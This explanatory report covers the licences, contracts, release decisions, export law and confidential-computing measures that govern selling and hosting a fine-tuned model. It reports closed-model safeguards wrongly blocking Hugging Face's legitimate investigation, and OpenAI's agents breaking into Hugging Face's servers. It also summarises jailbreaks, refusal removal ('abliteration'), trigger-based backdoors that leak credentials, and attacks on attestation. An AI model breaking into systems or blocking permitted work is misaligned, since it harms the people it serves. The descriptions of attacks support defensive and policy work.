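The company's right to sell M depends on four layers: the licences for the data and the base model, the usage policy and customer contract, the developer's release decision, and the law. Security controls on M's weights keep other people from taking them, but don't give the company the right to sell M.

| Layer | Who writes it | What it can forbid | Who enforces it | How quickly permission can end |
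|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for data and base model | The rights holders, here the hospital and B's developer | Commercial use, certain purposes, passing on copies | The rights holder, usually through a court | Depends on the terms; some licences end only after a breach |
| Usage policy and contract | The supplier, though large customers negotiate | Particular uses, users or countries | The supplier, by closing accounts or training the model to refuse | Within hours for a hosted service; through a court for a delivered copy |
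| Release decision | The developer's management | Any release, or release without safeguards | The developer's own staff | At once for a service; never for published weights |
| Law | Legislatures and regulators | Sales to certain people or countries, unsafe products | Regulators and courts | Within hours, if a government orders it |

The layers also treat silence differently. Anyone who needs a licence to copy or adapt a work and doesn't have one may not go ahead, so a missing licence counts as a refusal. So does a missing release decision, if the company requires approval before every launch. The law mostly works the other way, since a sale is legal unless some rule forbids it. In the algebra of Bonatti and colleagues, the deployment rights for a model are

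(L_D & L_B & C & R) − D̄

Here L_D and L_B are the uses that the licences for the data and the base model permit, C is what the usage policy and contract permit, R is what the developer has approved, and D̄ is everything the law forbids. If a licence doesn't govern the model, its set contains every use, just as a missing cap on AWS restricts nothing. The company believes the data licence doesn't govern the model, while the hospital believes L_D contains only research.

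### Which licence terms carry over to a new model?

Some licences explicitly cover models made from the original. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, known as the licence of the image generator Stable Diffusion, allows commercial use but lists forbidden purposes. Anyone who distributes a derived model must impose the same list on its users. Meta's licence for Llama 2 also covers derived models, and the largest technology companies need separate permission from Meta. Apache-2.0, a permissive licence common for code and models, requires little more than keeping the original notices.

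Suppose a developer uses Apache-2.0 training code to fine-tune an OpenRAIL-M model on a dataset under CC-BY-NC-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use.

| Component | Commercial use | What later users must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Training code (Apache-2.0) | Yes | Notices, if they receive the code |
| Base model (OpenRAIL-M) | Yes, except for forbidden purposes | The same forbidden purposes |
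| Dataset (CC-BY-NC-4.0) | No | No commercial use, if the licence reaches the model |

The permissive code licence can't loosen the restrictions in the other two licences. If the developer publishes the new model under Apache-2.0, the developer is offering users rights it never had. At a minimum, the bans on certain purposes still apply.

Lawyers disagree about the effect of the dataset's licence. A Creative Commons licence restricts only uses that need permission under copyright or similar rights. If a court treats the training as fair use, the developer didn't need permission and the ban on commercial use has no effect. But if a court follows the German ruling on memorised works, the weights may be an infringing copy. A private agreement like the hospital's binds the company even where copyright law requires no permission, because the company promised to follow it.

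Two licences can also impose incompatible duties. The GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used software licence, forbids distributors from adding restrictions, while OpenRAIL-M requires them to pass on its own restrictions. If a product combines GPL code and an OpenRAIL-M model so closely that they count as one work, its developer can run it privately but can't lawfully distribute it. To distribute it, the developer would have to separate the parts or get different terms from one of the rights holders.

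### How common are licence conflicts?

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) examined the supply chains of software built on language models, including the models' datasets and base models, and found at least one licence conflict in 52% of them. Among conflicts between models and datasets, the most common (25.55%) was an Apache-2.0 model whose dataset had no licence. Apache-2.0 models with non-commercial datasets were also common. Conflicts between models and their base models often came from small differences in the rules on attribution, liability and patents, and 4.08% of these conflicts involved an Apache-2.0 model built on Llama 2.

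The 52% figure doesn't show how many developers would lose a lawsuit, because it includes problems of very different seriousness. A dataset's owner may have forgotten to add a licence and be happy to supply one, whereas the owner of a non-commercial dataset has deliberately refused commercial use.

Restrictions also become hard to find as people pass models on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers dropped restrictive terms and published under a permissive licence. Someone who checks only the application's licence would miss the model's restrictions.

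The team also built a program that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications. The company could use such a tool to check B's licence against those of its other components. The tool could not settle whether a dataset's terms apply to a trained model. The hospital's agreement is also a private contract that no public repository lists.

### When a customer rejects the usage policy

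A usage policy can forbid lawful uses that the supplier considers harmful. A supplier that hosts the model can also watch for violations. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could detect this use partly because it runs the models itself.

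The US Department of Defense refused to accept such limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises Anthropic's court filing, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

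The Defense Department held that a private vendor should not dictate how the department uses technology it has bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. The department based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged its use of them in separate courts.

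The courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority was mainly concerned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might change its design to block work the department considers authorised.

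Those two findings are compatible because a supplier that cannot access a deployed model can still train new refusals into the next version. The majority held that the statute depends on what a supplier does, not on its reasons, though it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Anthropic objects that this reading could make almost any government contractor a supply chain risk.

The dispute remained unresolved in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

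Neither side imposed its rule on the other. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the department started removing Claude from its systems, which is how an intersection works when two parties can't agree on terms. But the government, unlike an ordinary customer, could also bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so Anthropic's refusal affected its sales to other companies too.

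### Release decisions and vetted users

The developer also has to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Kembery and colleagues recommend that companies publish their criteria for extending, withdrawing or refusing access. They also want evaluators to test how different styles of access affect a model's dangerous abilities and its resistance to jailbreaking (attempts to get round its safeguards). A model that refuses dangerous questions in a chat window may answer them after fine-tuning, so testing it only in a chat window can't justify releasing its weights.

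A developer can give different users different versions of a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of Mythos and held it back from wide release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On 9 June 2026 it launched Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse for cybersecurity tasks. It gave Mythos 5 to a much smaller group. Access to the more dangerous functions therefore depended on who the user was, as in attribute-based access control.

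Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that no tester found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, so it also monitored Fable's use and required 30-day retention of customer data to investigate attacks.

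Anthropic's retention rule helps catch attackers, but it can conflict with other layers. If the hospital required the company to protect patients by deleting their records from every outside service immediately, the company could not send those records to Fable.

The published criteria for vetted access are brief. In late June 2026, Anthropic described those receiving Mythos 5 as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", and the government approved the deployment. Another developer released new models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. These descriptions include the kind of user the developers wanted, but not what applicants must prove or how they can appeal a rejection. Vetting an organisation also doesn't show that each employee or contractor there is trustworthy.

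### The order to suspend Fable and Mythos

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government overrode Anthropic's release decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain an export licence before giving Mythos or Fable to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could normally serve anyone the law didn't forbid, but it now needed explicit permission to serve these users.

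Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It said it had no feasible way to block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including millions of Americans whose use the order did not forbid. An enforcement point can't apply a rule about nationality without a record of the user's nationality, so the only safe response was to refuse every request.

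The government cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia might use the models. Anthropic believed that the immediate cause of the restrictions was a jailbreak of Fable 5. It argued that the technique had uncovered only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to stop unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

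On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after the department relaxed the controls. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

For Fable, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though that figure doesn't measure how well it would resist other techniques. The classifier sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Government researchers called both the new and the earlier safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to The Free Press Journal.

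Lawyers questioned whether the order was lawful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, raises three main objections:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export agency had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.
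- The rules on military intelligence apply to particular countries, yet the order covered every foreign person in the world.

Congress was also considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access, which suggests that the agency lacked that power. However, the lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for its concern. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

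### Current law on exports and frontier models

The US has no general export control aimed specifically at model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exporting some closed-weight models. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), withdrew it through a new rule in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the withdrawal removed the specific control on weights. An order to a single company, like the one to Anthropic, is still possible.

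The November rule mainly concerns advanced chips and the computing power that data centres rent out. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop foreign companies from avoiding chip controls by using computers in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", about the same as 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

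If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the government presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Lawyers also dispute the authority of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) here. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that export rules don't cover the service of providing computing power.

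The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that modifies another firm's model can also become a provider. The Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original, far more than ordinary fine-tuning of B would need.

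California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers don't need a state licence to release a model, so the company still decides whether to release it.

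### Can the company sell M abroad?

Suppose the foreign customer is a clinic that will query M on the company's servers and never receive the weights. Suppose also that the licence for B permits the sale of derived models if their users agree to a list of prohibited uses.

| Layer | Answer | Where lawyers could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for B | Yes, if the clinic accepts the forbidden purposes | Little |
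| Hospital's agreement | Silent | Whether the limit to research covers M |
| Contract with the clinic | Yes, once both sides sign | Who pays if M gives harmful advice |
| Release decision | Not until someone who did not train M approves it | None; this is the company's own rule |
| Privacy law | Depends on what M has memorised | Whether M itself contains personal data |
| Export law | Probably yes for an ordinary clinic, after checks on its identity and ownership | Whether answering queries is an export |
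| Law in the clinic's country | Depends on how the clinic uses M | Whether M is a medical device |

The company should not sell M yet, because the hospital has not agreed. The company might win in court by arguing that the agreement covers only records, but a commercial service for a foreign clinic is hard to describe as research. If the company is wrong, it could owe damages and have to withdraw M after the clinic has come to depend on it, which would cost much more than asking the hospital first.

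Privacy law gives the hospital another reason to insist on tests. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. Later that year the European Data Protection Board took the stricter view that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. On the Board's view, the company would have to examine M. If patient data remained in M, the company would need a legal basis for using it, and answers containing patient details could amount to sending health records abroad.

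Export law is less likely to prevent the sale, because no general US control applies specifically to M's weights and the weights stay on the company's servers. The company still has to check that the clinic is not under sanctions or acting for a forbidden user. If the company rents advanced chips in another country, the data centre's operator may also ask who ultimately owns the clinic.

The clinic's intended use could matter more. A tool that summarises medical articles may need no special approval, while one that recommends doses may count as a medical device in the clinic's country. The company should therefore specify the permitted medical uses in the contract and test M for them before deciding whether to release it.

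If the hospital agrees in writing, the tests find no patient data and the remaining checks pass, the company can sell access to M. The consent should also specify what happens if the hospital later withdraws it. The company can switch off a hosted service the same day, but the clinic may need several weeks to replace it. If the hospital refuses consent, the company can still offer B to the clinic.

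### Should developers release weights openly?

Open-weight models remove much of this dependence on a supplier. When Anthropic disabled Fable, its customers could not keep it running. An organisation with its own copy of an open model could have kept running it, subject to the licence and the law. It could also keep using the same version, so it would not have the Defense Department's worry that a supplier might add restrictions later.

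In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights. They accepted that open models carry real risks but argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Hugging Face had used open models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. Its staff first tried closed models, but the safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it.

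Kembery and colleagues add that restricting access can slow safety research and leave a few companies with most of the power over AI. For example, speakers of less common languages may depend on outsiders to fine-tune a model to serve them better. If only the model's developer may fine-tune it, those speakers have to wait until the developer considers the work worthwhile.

Critics reply that a developer can't enforce safeguards on a copy someone else controls. Users can remove a model's tendency to refuse, a process known as "abliteration", and Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". That number shows that removing refusals is common, but not how many of the models are dangerous, since it can include small models and several versions of the same one. The developer also can no longer see misuse, close accounts or recall the model.

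Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the companies' claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, though that doesn't show their arguments are wrong. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open ones.

Some of the evidence against open models also applies to closed ones. Researchers at the security company Mindgard took a week to jailbreak Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that it then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. They interfered with the model's system instructions, and attackers can also jailbreak closed models through prompts. But a company hosting a closed model can watch for the attack and update its safeguards, while people who already have an open model can keep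 using the vulnerable version.

Outside scrutiny also has limits. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how researchers used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba. When a particular trigger appeared in its input, the model output a project's passwords and other credentials. In another experiment, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Anyone could inspect the altered weights, but it would be hard to tell from them what the changes did.

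A digital signature can prove that a downloaded file is the one its developer published. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend checking the signature before testing the model's behaviour. They also advise organisations that run open models to supply their own filters, access limits and monitoring. These measures help a responsible company protect its users, but they don't restrain someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

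The case for release is strongest when people can already get similar abilities elsewhere, because withholding one more model would prevent little harm. If a model adds a serious new danger, the case is weakest, because the developer can't undo a mistaken release. Withholding a model is usually easier to reverse, although Kembery and colleagues note that excessive restriction may also have lasting effects. They suggest that developers consider offering fine-tuning through a service, which would let outsiders do more work on a model without receiving its weights.

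M would be a poor candidate for open release even if the hospital approved its sale to the clinic, because anyone with the weights could keep searching them for patient data.

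## Can a developer keep control of weights on someone else's hardware?

Some customers want to run a model on their own machines. Suppose the clinic abroad isn't allowed to send its patients' questions out of the building, so it asks the company to install M there. The contract can forbid the clinic from copying M or running it anywhere else. But if the clinic's administrators can read the weights, they can break the contract, and the company may never find out. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, AI developers face similar requests for their most valuable models, including from customers who use "sovereign clouds" that stay within one country's borders.

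One way to keep control is to send the weights encrypted and release the key only to a program the developer has approved, running in hardware that the customer's administrators cannot inspect. The developer can then enforce its terms on the customer's hardware by controlling the key's release. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) points out that moving a model onto a customer's infrastructure changes who must verify the system before anyone releases sensitive assets to it.

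### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading its contents. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), presents a design for running models in TEEs. The design relies on three properties of a TEE: even the operating system cannot read the protected memory, the usual debugging tools do not work inside it, and the hardware can produce signed proof of which program is running.

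Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed specially written software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, explains that newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs ordinary programs. This is far more convenient for a large model, but the protected area includes an entire operating system, and a flaw anywhere in it could expose the weights.

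The model does most of its calculations on an accelerator, which is separate from the main processor and also needs protection. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, can receive encrypted data and isolate their own memory. An accelerator without these features can be attached to the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) so that no other program can use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this second arrangement is not fully secure, because data travels between the two devices unencrypted.

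### Attestation

The company also needs attestation, which provides evidence that the clinic has started the approved program in a genuine TEE. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that can be traced back to the manufacturer. If anyone changes the program, the measurement changes.

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat service that uses attestation to protect its users. Before sending a message, the user's computer requests signed reports from the server's AMD processor and H100 GPU. The reports show that both chips are genuine and running in confidential mode. The user's computer then compares the program's measurement with one the researchers have published, and sends the message only if they match.

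A matching measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting weights, it still has that function inside a TEE, so someone has to read the code before approving it.

### Key release, step by step

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for setting the conditions under which a program may decrypt a model. In the Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains that the manifest identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements and states what hardware evidence the program must supply. The developer signs the manifest together with a custodian, who runs the service that releases the key.

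For M, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights and sends them to the clinic. The key stays with the key broker, a program that the custodian runs.
2. The clinic starts the serving program in a TEE, and the program requests a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report that contains the challenge, the measurement and the public key. If the manifest requires it, the accelerator signs a report on its own state.
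4. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, makes sure that nobody has revoked them, confirms that the challenge is fresh, and compares the measurement with the manifest.
5. If every check passes, the broker encrypts M's key with the temporary public key and sends it to the program.
6. The program decrypts M inside protected memory and starts answering questions.

The challenge prevents the clinic from saving a valid report and reusing it later while running a different program. The temporary key stops relay attacks, in which an attacker forwards a report from someone else's approved machine. The attacker would receive an encrypted copy of M's key that only the approved machine could decrypt.

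The broker must also know in advance which manifest governs M. Otherwise, the clinic could write its own permissive manifest, sign it correctly and submit it with the request.

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out much the same sequence for proprietary models on customers' machines, and its verifier also rejects unexpected firmware and disabled security features. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design likewise binds a temporary key to the signed report. This agreement is a good sign for the protocol, but it is little evidence that the hardware is secure, because all three designs depend on the same few chip makers.

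### What OPAQUE has tested

OPAQUE published 91 test cases with the standard, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, custody while the model is running, and the lineage of derived models. The reference software passes all of them. In a separate demonstration, Siddique sent the broker one request with an approved measurement and one with a changed measurement. The broker returned a key for the first request and refused the second, giving the reason.

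These tests check the software's logic with made-up certificates. The public demonstration runs the broker and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, uses a placeholder instead of a real key, and never loads a model. The test suite also skips the cryptographic check of the accelerator's report. The Agentic AI Foundation's article calls the suite a self-test, not an independent certification.

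OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and that two independent builds of its software toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This is useful evidence that the procedure works on real chips, but it comes from the company that designed the procedure. The company in the invented case would have to repeat the hardware test on the clinic's machines before relying on the procedure.

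### Combining three parties' conditions

Suppose the hospital has agreed to this sale on condition that nobody at the clinic can read M's weights, and the clinic requires that the company not see its patients' questions. Attestation can help with some of the parties' terms but not others.

| Who sets the term | Term | What attestation can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Only the reviewed program may decrypt M | That this program is running |
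| Hospital | The program must not export the weights | That the program is the one the hospital's experts reviewed |
| Clinic | The program must not store or send out patients' questions | That the program is the one the clinic's experts reviewed |
| Developer of B | No use for forbidden purposes | Nothing about purpose |
| Law | M must stay in the clinic's country | The type of chip and its software, but not which building it is in |

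For the first three terms, each party can list the program versions it accepts. Let A be such a list and m the measurement in the signed report. The broker may release the key only if its other checks pass and

m ∈ A_company ∩ A_hospital ∩ A_clinic

The intersection rule applies here too, so a version the hospital has not yet reviewed counts as refused. The parties must agree on the combined list before anyone signs the manifest, because WCM requires signatures only from the developer and the custodian. If the hospital is neither, it depends on the company to include its terms.

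The rule complicates updates because every security fix changes the measurement, and all three parties must then approve the new version. If the hospital takes a month to approve it, the clinic must either keep running a program with a known flaw or stop using M.

The clinic can enforce its condition at a second point by having its computers check the program's attestation before sending a question, as in the Hazy Research service. M then answers a patient's question only if the broker has released the key and the clinic has sent the question. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* argues that attestation must be mutual when a proprietary model processes private data.

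Whoever compiles the program could also add something to it. If the company compiles it, the clinic can't be sure that the finished program matches the code it reviewed, and the company has the same worry if the clinic compiles it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which identical source code always produces an identical file. Each side compiles the program separately, and they compare the results.

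They also want all parties to be able to audit the source code. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* is less strict and suggests that the parties can usually agree on signed files, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code, although code that handles customers' data may still need a review or an outside audit. For M, the stricter approach would do the company little harm, because the serving program only loads and runs a model and should contain no secrets. The company can show the code to the hospital and the clinic without revealing how it made M.

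If the clinic's questions stayed private, the company could no longer watch for misuse unless the program sent it reports, and the clinic would want to approve what those reports contained. The program itself would therefore have to limit the number of queries.

### Who holds the key?

Whoever controls the key broker may be able to bypass all these conditions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key management system, the service that stores the key and decides who may use it:

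- A cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, and some can check attestation reports. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights, as the engineer could have done in the AWS example with permission to edit M's key policy.
- A service on the model owner's own machine avoids dependence on the cloud provider. The owner has to secure the connection and build software that validates attestation reports correctly, which is difficult.
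- A service inside the TEE creates the key there and never lets it out. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but some current TEEs lack the permanent storage that would make it easy to build.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against letting anyone but the model's owner run the key service if only software policies protect it, because another operator who obtained the encrypted file could decrypt the weights. The warning is relevant to Nvidia's procedure, in which the model provider loads its keys into an on-premises key service. If the clinic's administrators ran that service, they would be responsible for protecting M from their own clinic.

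The hospital might want control of the key to enforce its own consent, but if it held the whole key, it could read M, which also contains the company's work. The company could instead encrypt M's key in two layers and let the hospital hold the key to one of them. M would start only if both organisations approved the request, and neither could decrypt M alone. This goes beyond what WCM's two signatures provide, but it adds another service that has to stay online.

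### Withdrawing access

If the hospital withdraws its consent, the company can tell the broker to refuse further requests for M's key. That stops the clinic from starting M again. But a copy that is already running has the key in memory and could continue for months if nobody restarted it.

WCM therefore requires the program to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it fails to renew in time, it must stop answering and erase the key. The clinic can't remove this rule from the program without changing the measurement, and disconnecting the server from the internet only makes the authorisation run out. With an interval of 24 hours, M would stop within a day of the hospital's withdrawal.

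A shorter renewal interval lets the company shut M down sooner but makes the clinic more dependent on the broker. If the program had to renew every hour, a three-hour fault at the broker during the clinic's working day would shut M down. If the contract promises the clinic notice, the broker should keep renewing until the notice period ends. An immediate shutdown makes more sense after a theft.

The timer needs a clock that the clinic can't change. The designs assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the server's ordinary clock. If the timer relied on that clock, a clinic could slow it down to extend an authorisation past its expiry. Marking the key as deleted in the program also isn't enough to erase it, because its bytes may remain in memory. The Agentic AI Foundation's article leaves both problems to the teams that deploy the system.

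An attacker could also exploit an old version of the program. Suppose the company fixes a flaw that lets an attacker take over version 1, but leaves version 1's measurement on the approved list. Someone at the clinic could start version 1 again, obtain M's key legitimately and then use the flaw to copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The company can prevent it by removing the old measurement as soon as the new version is running.

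The company cannot recall decrypted copies, and a thief could keep even the encrypted file in case the key leaks or the encryption becomes breakable. The company should require the clinic to delete the encrypted file when the contract ends, although it again has only the contract to rely on.

### What does the protection cost?

Cryptographers have ways to protect a calculation without special hardware, but these are not yet practical for large models. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is too slow and immature for this purpose, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, but MIRI's article reports that they slow the model by several orders of magnitude.

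A TEE avoids most of that overhead because the chip works on decrypted numbers. The remaining overhead comes mainly from encrypting data on its way in and out. If M is a 16-gigabyte file on one accelerator, the program loads the weights once, when it starts, and a 1,000-word question adds only about six kilobytes. Splitting a model across many accelerators adds more work because the chips constantly exchange data, and each exchange needs protection. The slowdown depends on the chips, the model and the length of the questions, so the company should measure it on the clinic's servers before promising a response time.

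### Physical attacks and stolen signing keys

The clinic owns the building, so its staff can open the server and attach equipment to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several hardware weaknesses, including cold boot attacks, which recover data left in memory chips after a restart, and side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing. Help Net Security reports that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and that OPAQUE refers to this work but does not claim to have solved the problem. Thiergart and colleagues noted that chip makers exclude such attacks from their security claims. This exclusion matters more in the clinic's server room than in a guarded data centre.

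A stolen signing key is worse than a single leak. An attacker who extracts one from a chip can sign a false report containing the approved measurement and the attacker's own temporary key. The broker would accept the report and send M's key to an ordinary computer. If the broker accepts any genuine chip of the right type, the stolen key doesn't have to come from the clinic. Revoking the chip's certificate helps only after someone discovers the theft.

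The developer also has to trust the manufacturers to design the chips correctly, protect their master keys and keep attackers out of their supply chains. Using several chips doesn't spread that risk when one depends on another. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the main processor for part of their protection, so a flaw in the processor can undermine the accelerator. That dependence is one reason the SL5 draft found current accelerators inadequate.

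M doesn't need to meet SL5. Encrypted weights and a well-run broker would probably stop a curious administrator, a criminal who broke into the clinic's network, or a manager who wanted to run M at a second site without paying. They would be much less reliable against an organisation with a hardware laboratory and unlimited time alone with the server. If the hospital considers that risk too high for a model that may have memorised patient records, the company could offer to run M in a third party's data centre in the clinic's country, using the same TEE and key broker. The clinic's staff would then have no physical access to the server, but the company and the hospital would have to trust the data centre's operator not to attack it.

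## How does access leak through contractors, services and AI agents?

The operator of the data centre that hosts M has its own employees, suppliers and programs, and many of them act with permissions that someone else delegated to them. A company delegates permissions when it hires a contractor to test its model, and a user does so when they ask an AI agent (a model that can take actions with software tools) to tidy a folder. Most work depends on delegation, but if a policy layer checks only the last person or program in the chain, it can approve a request that began with someone who has no permission.

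### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers ran a shared compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics about its own use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file in the compiler's home directory, where Tymshare kept its billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that directory.

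The customer could not have written to that file directly. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using.

The operating system allowed every write that either the customer or the compiler had permission to make, which exposed the billing file. Requiring both to have permission would have protected that file, but would also have stopped the compiler from saving its statistics, because customers had no right to write to the statistics file. The correct rule was to check the customer's permission for the debugging notes and the compiler's own permission for the statistics.

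Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some programs needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file kept growing. When Hardy last wrote them down, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

Hardy preferred capabilities, the unforgeable tickets in Lampson's scheme. The customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and the ticket both identifies the file and permits writing to it. A customer who has no ticket for the billing file can't pass one on. Hardy reported that his team's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, and that they ran fast. He was describing his own employer's technology, so independent measurements would be more convincing.

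Many online services still have the compiler's problem, Alan Karp wrote in a message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. A service checks who the user is and then fetches a file for them, but it can present only its own credential to the file store. It therefore needs permission to read every file any user might request. The file store cannot distinguish proper requests from improper ones, because both come from the same service. AWS service roles can create the same weakness when people are allowed to attach them to their own programs.

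### Following the chain

Suppose the company hires a contractor to test M. The contractor is allowed to edit test scripts, and a test server runs them under the server's role. That role can query M and read D, because some tests compare M's answers with patient records. The contractor has no permission to read D and isn't on the hospital's list, but can write a script that prints the records.

This is the same kind of route as the engineer's editable serving program in the access matrix, and effective access has to include it. For a chain that starts with the contractor and passes through n links, let Tᵢ be the actions that link i lets through and G the permissions of the last program in the chain. The access through that chain is

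T₁ & T₂ & … & Tₙ & G

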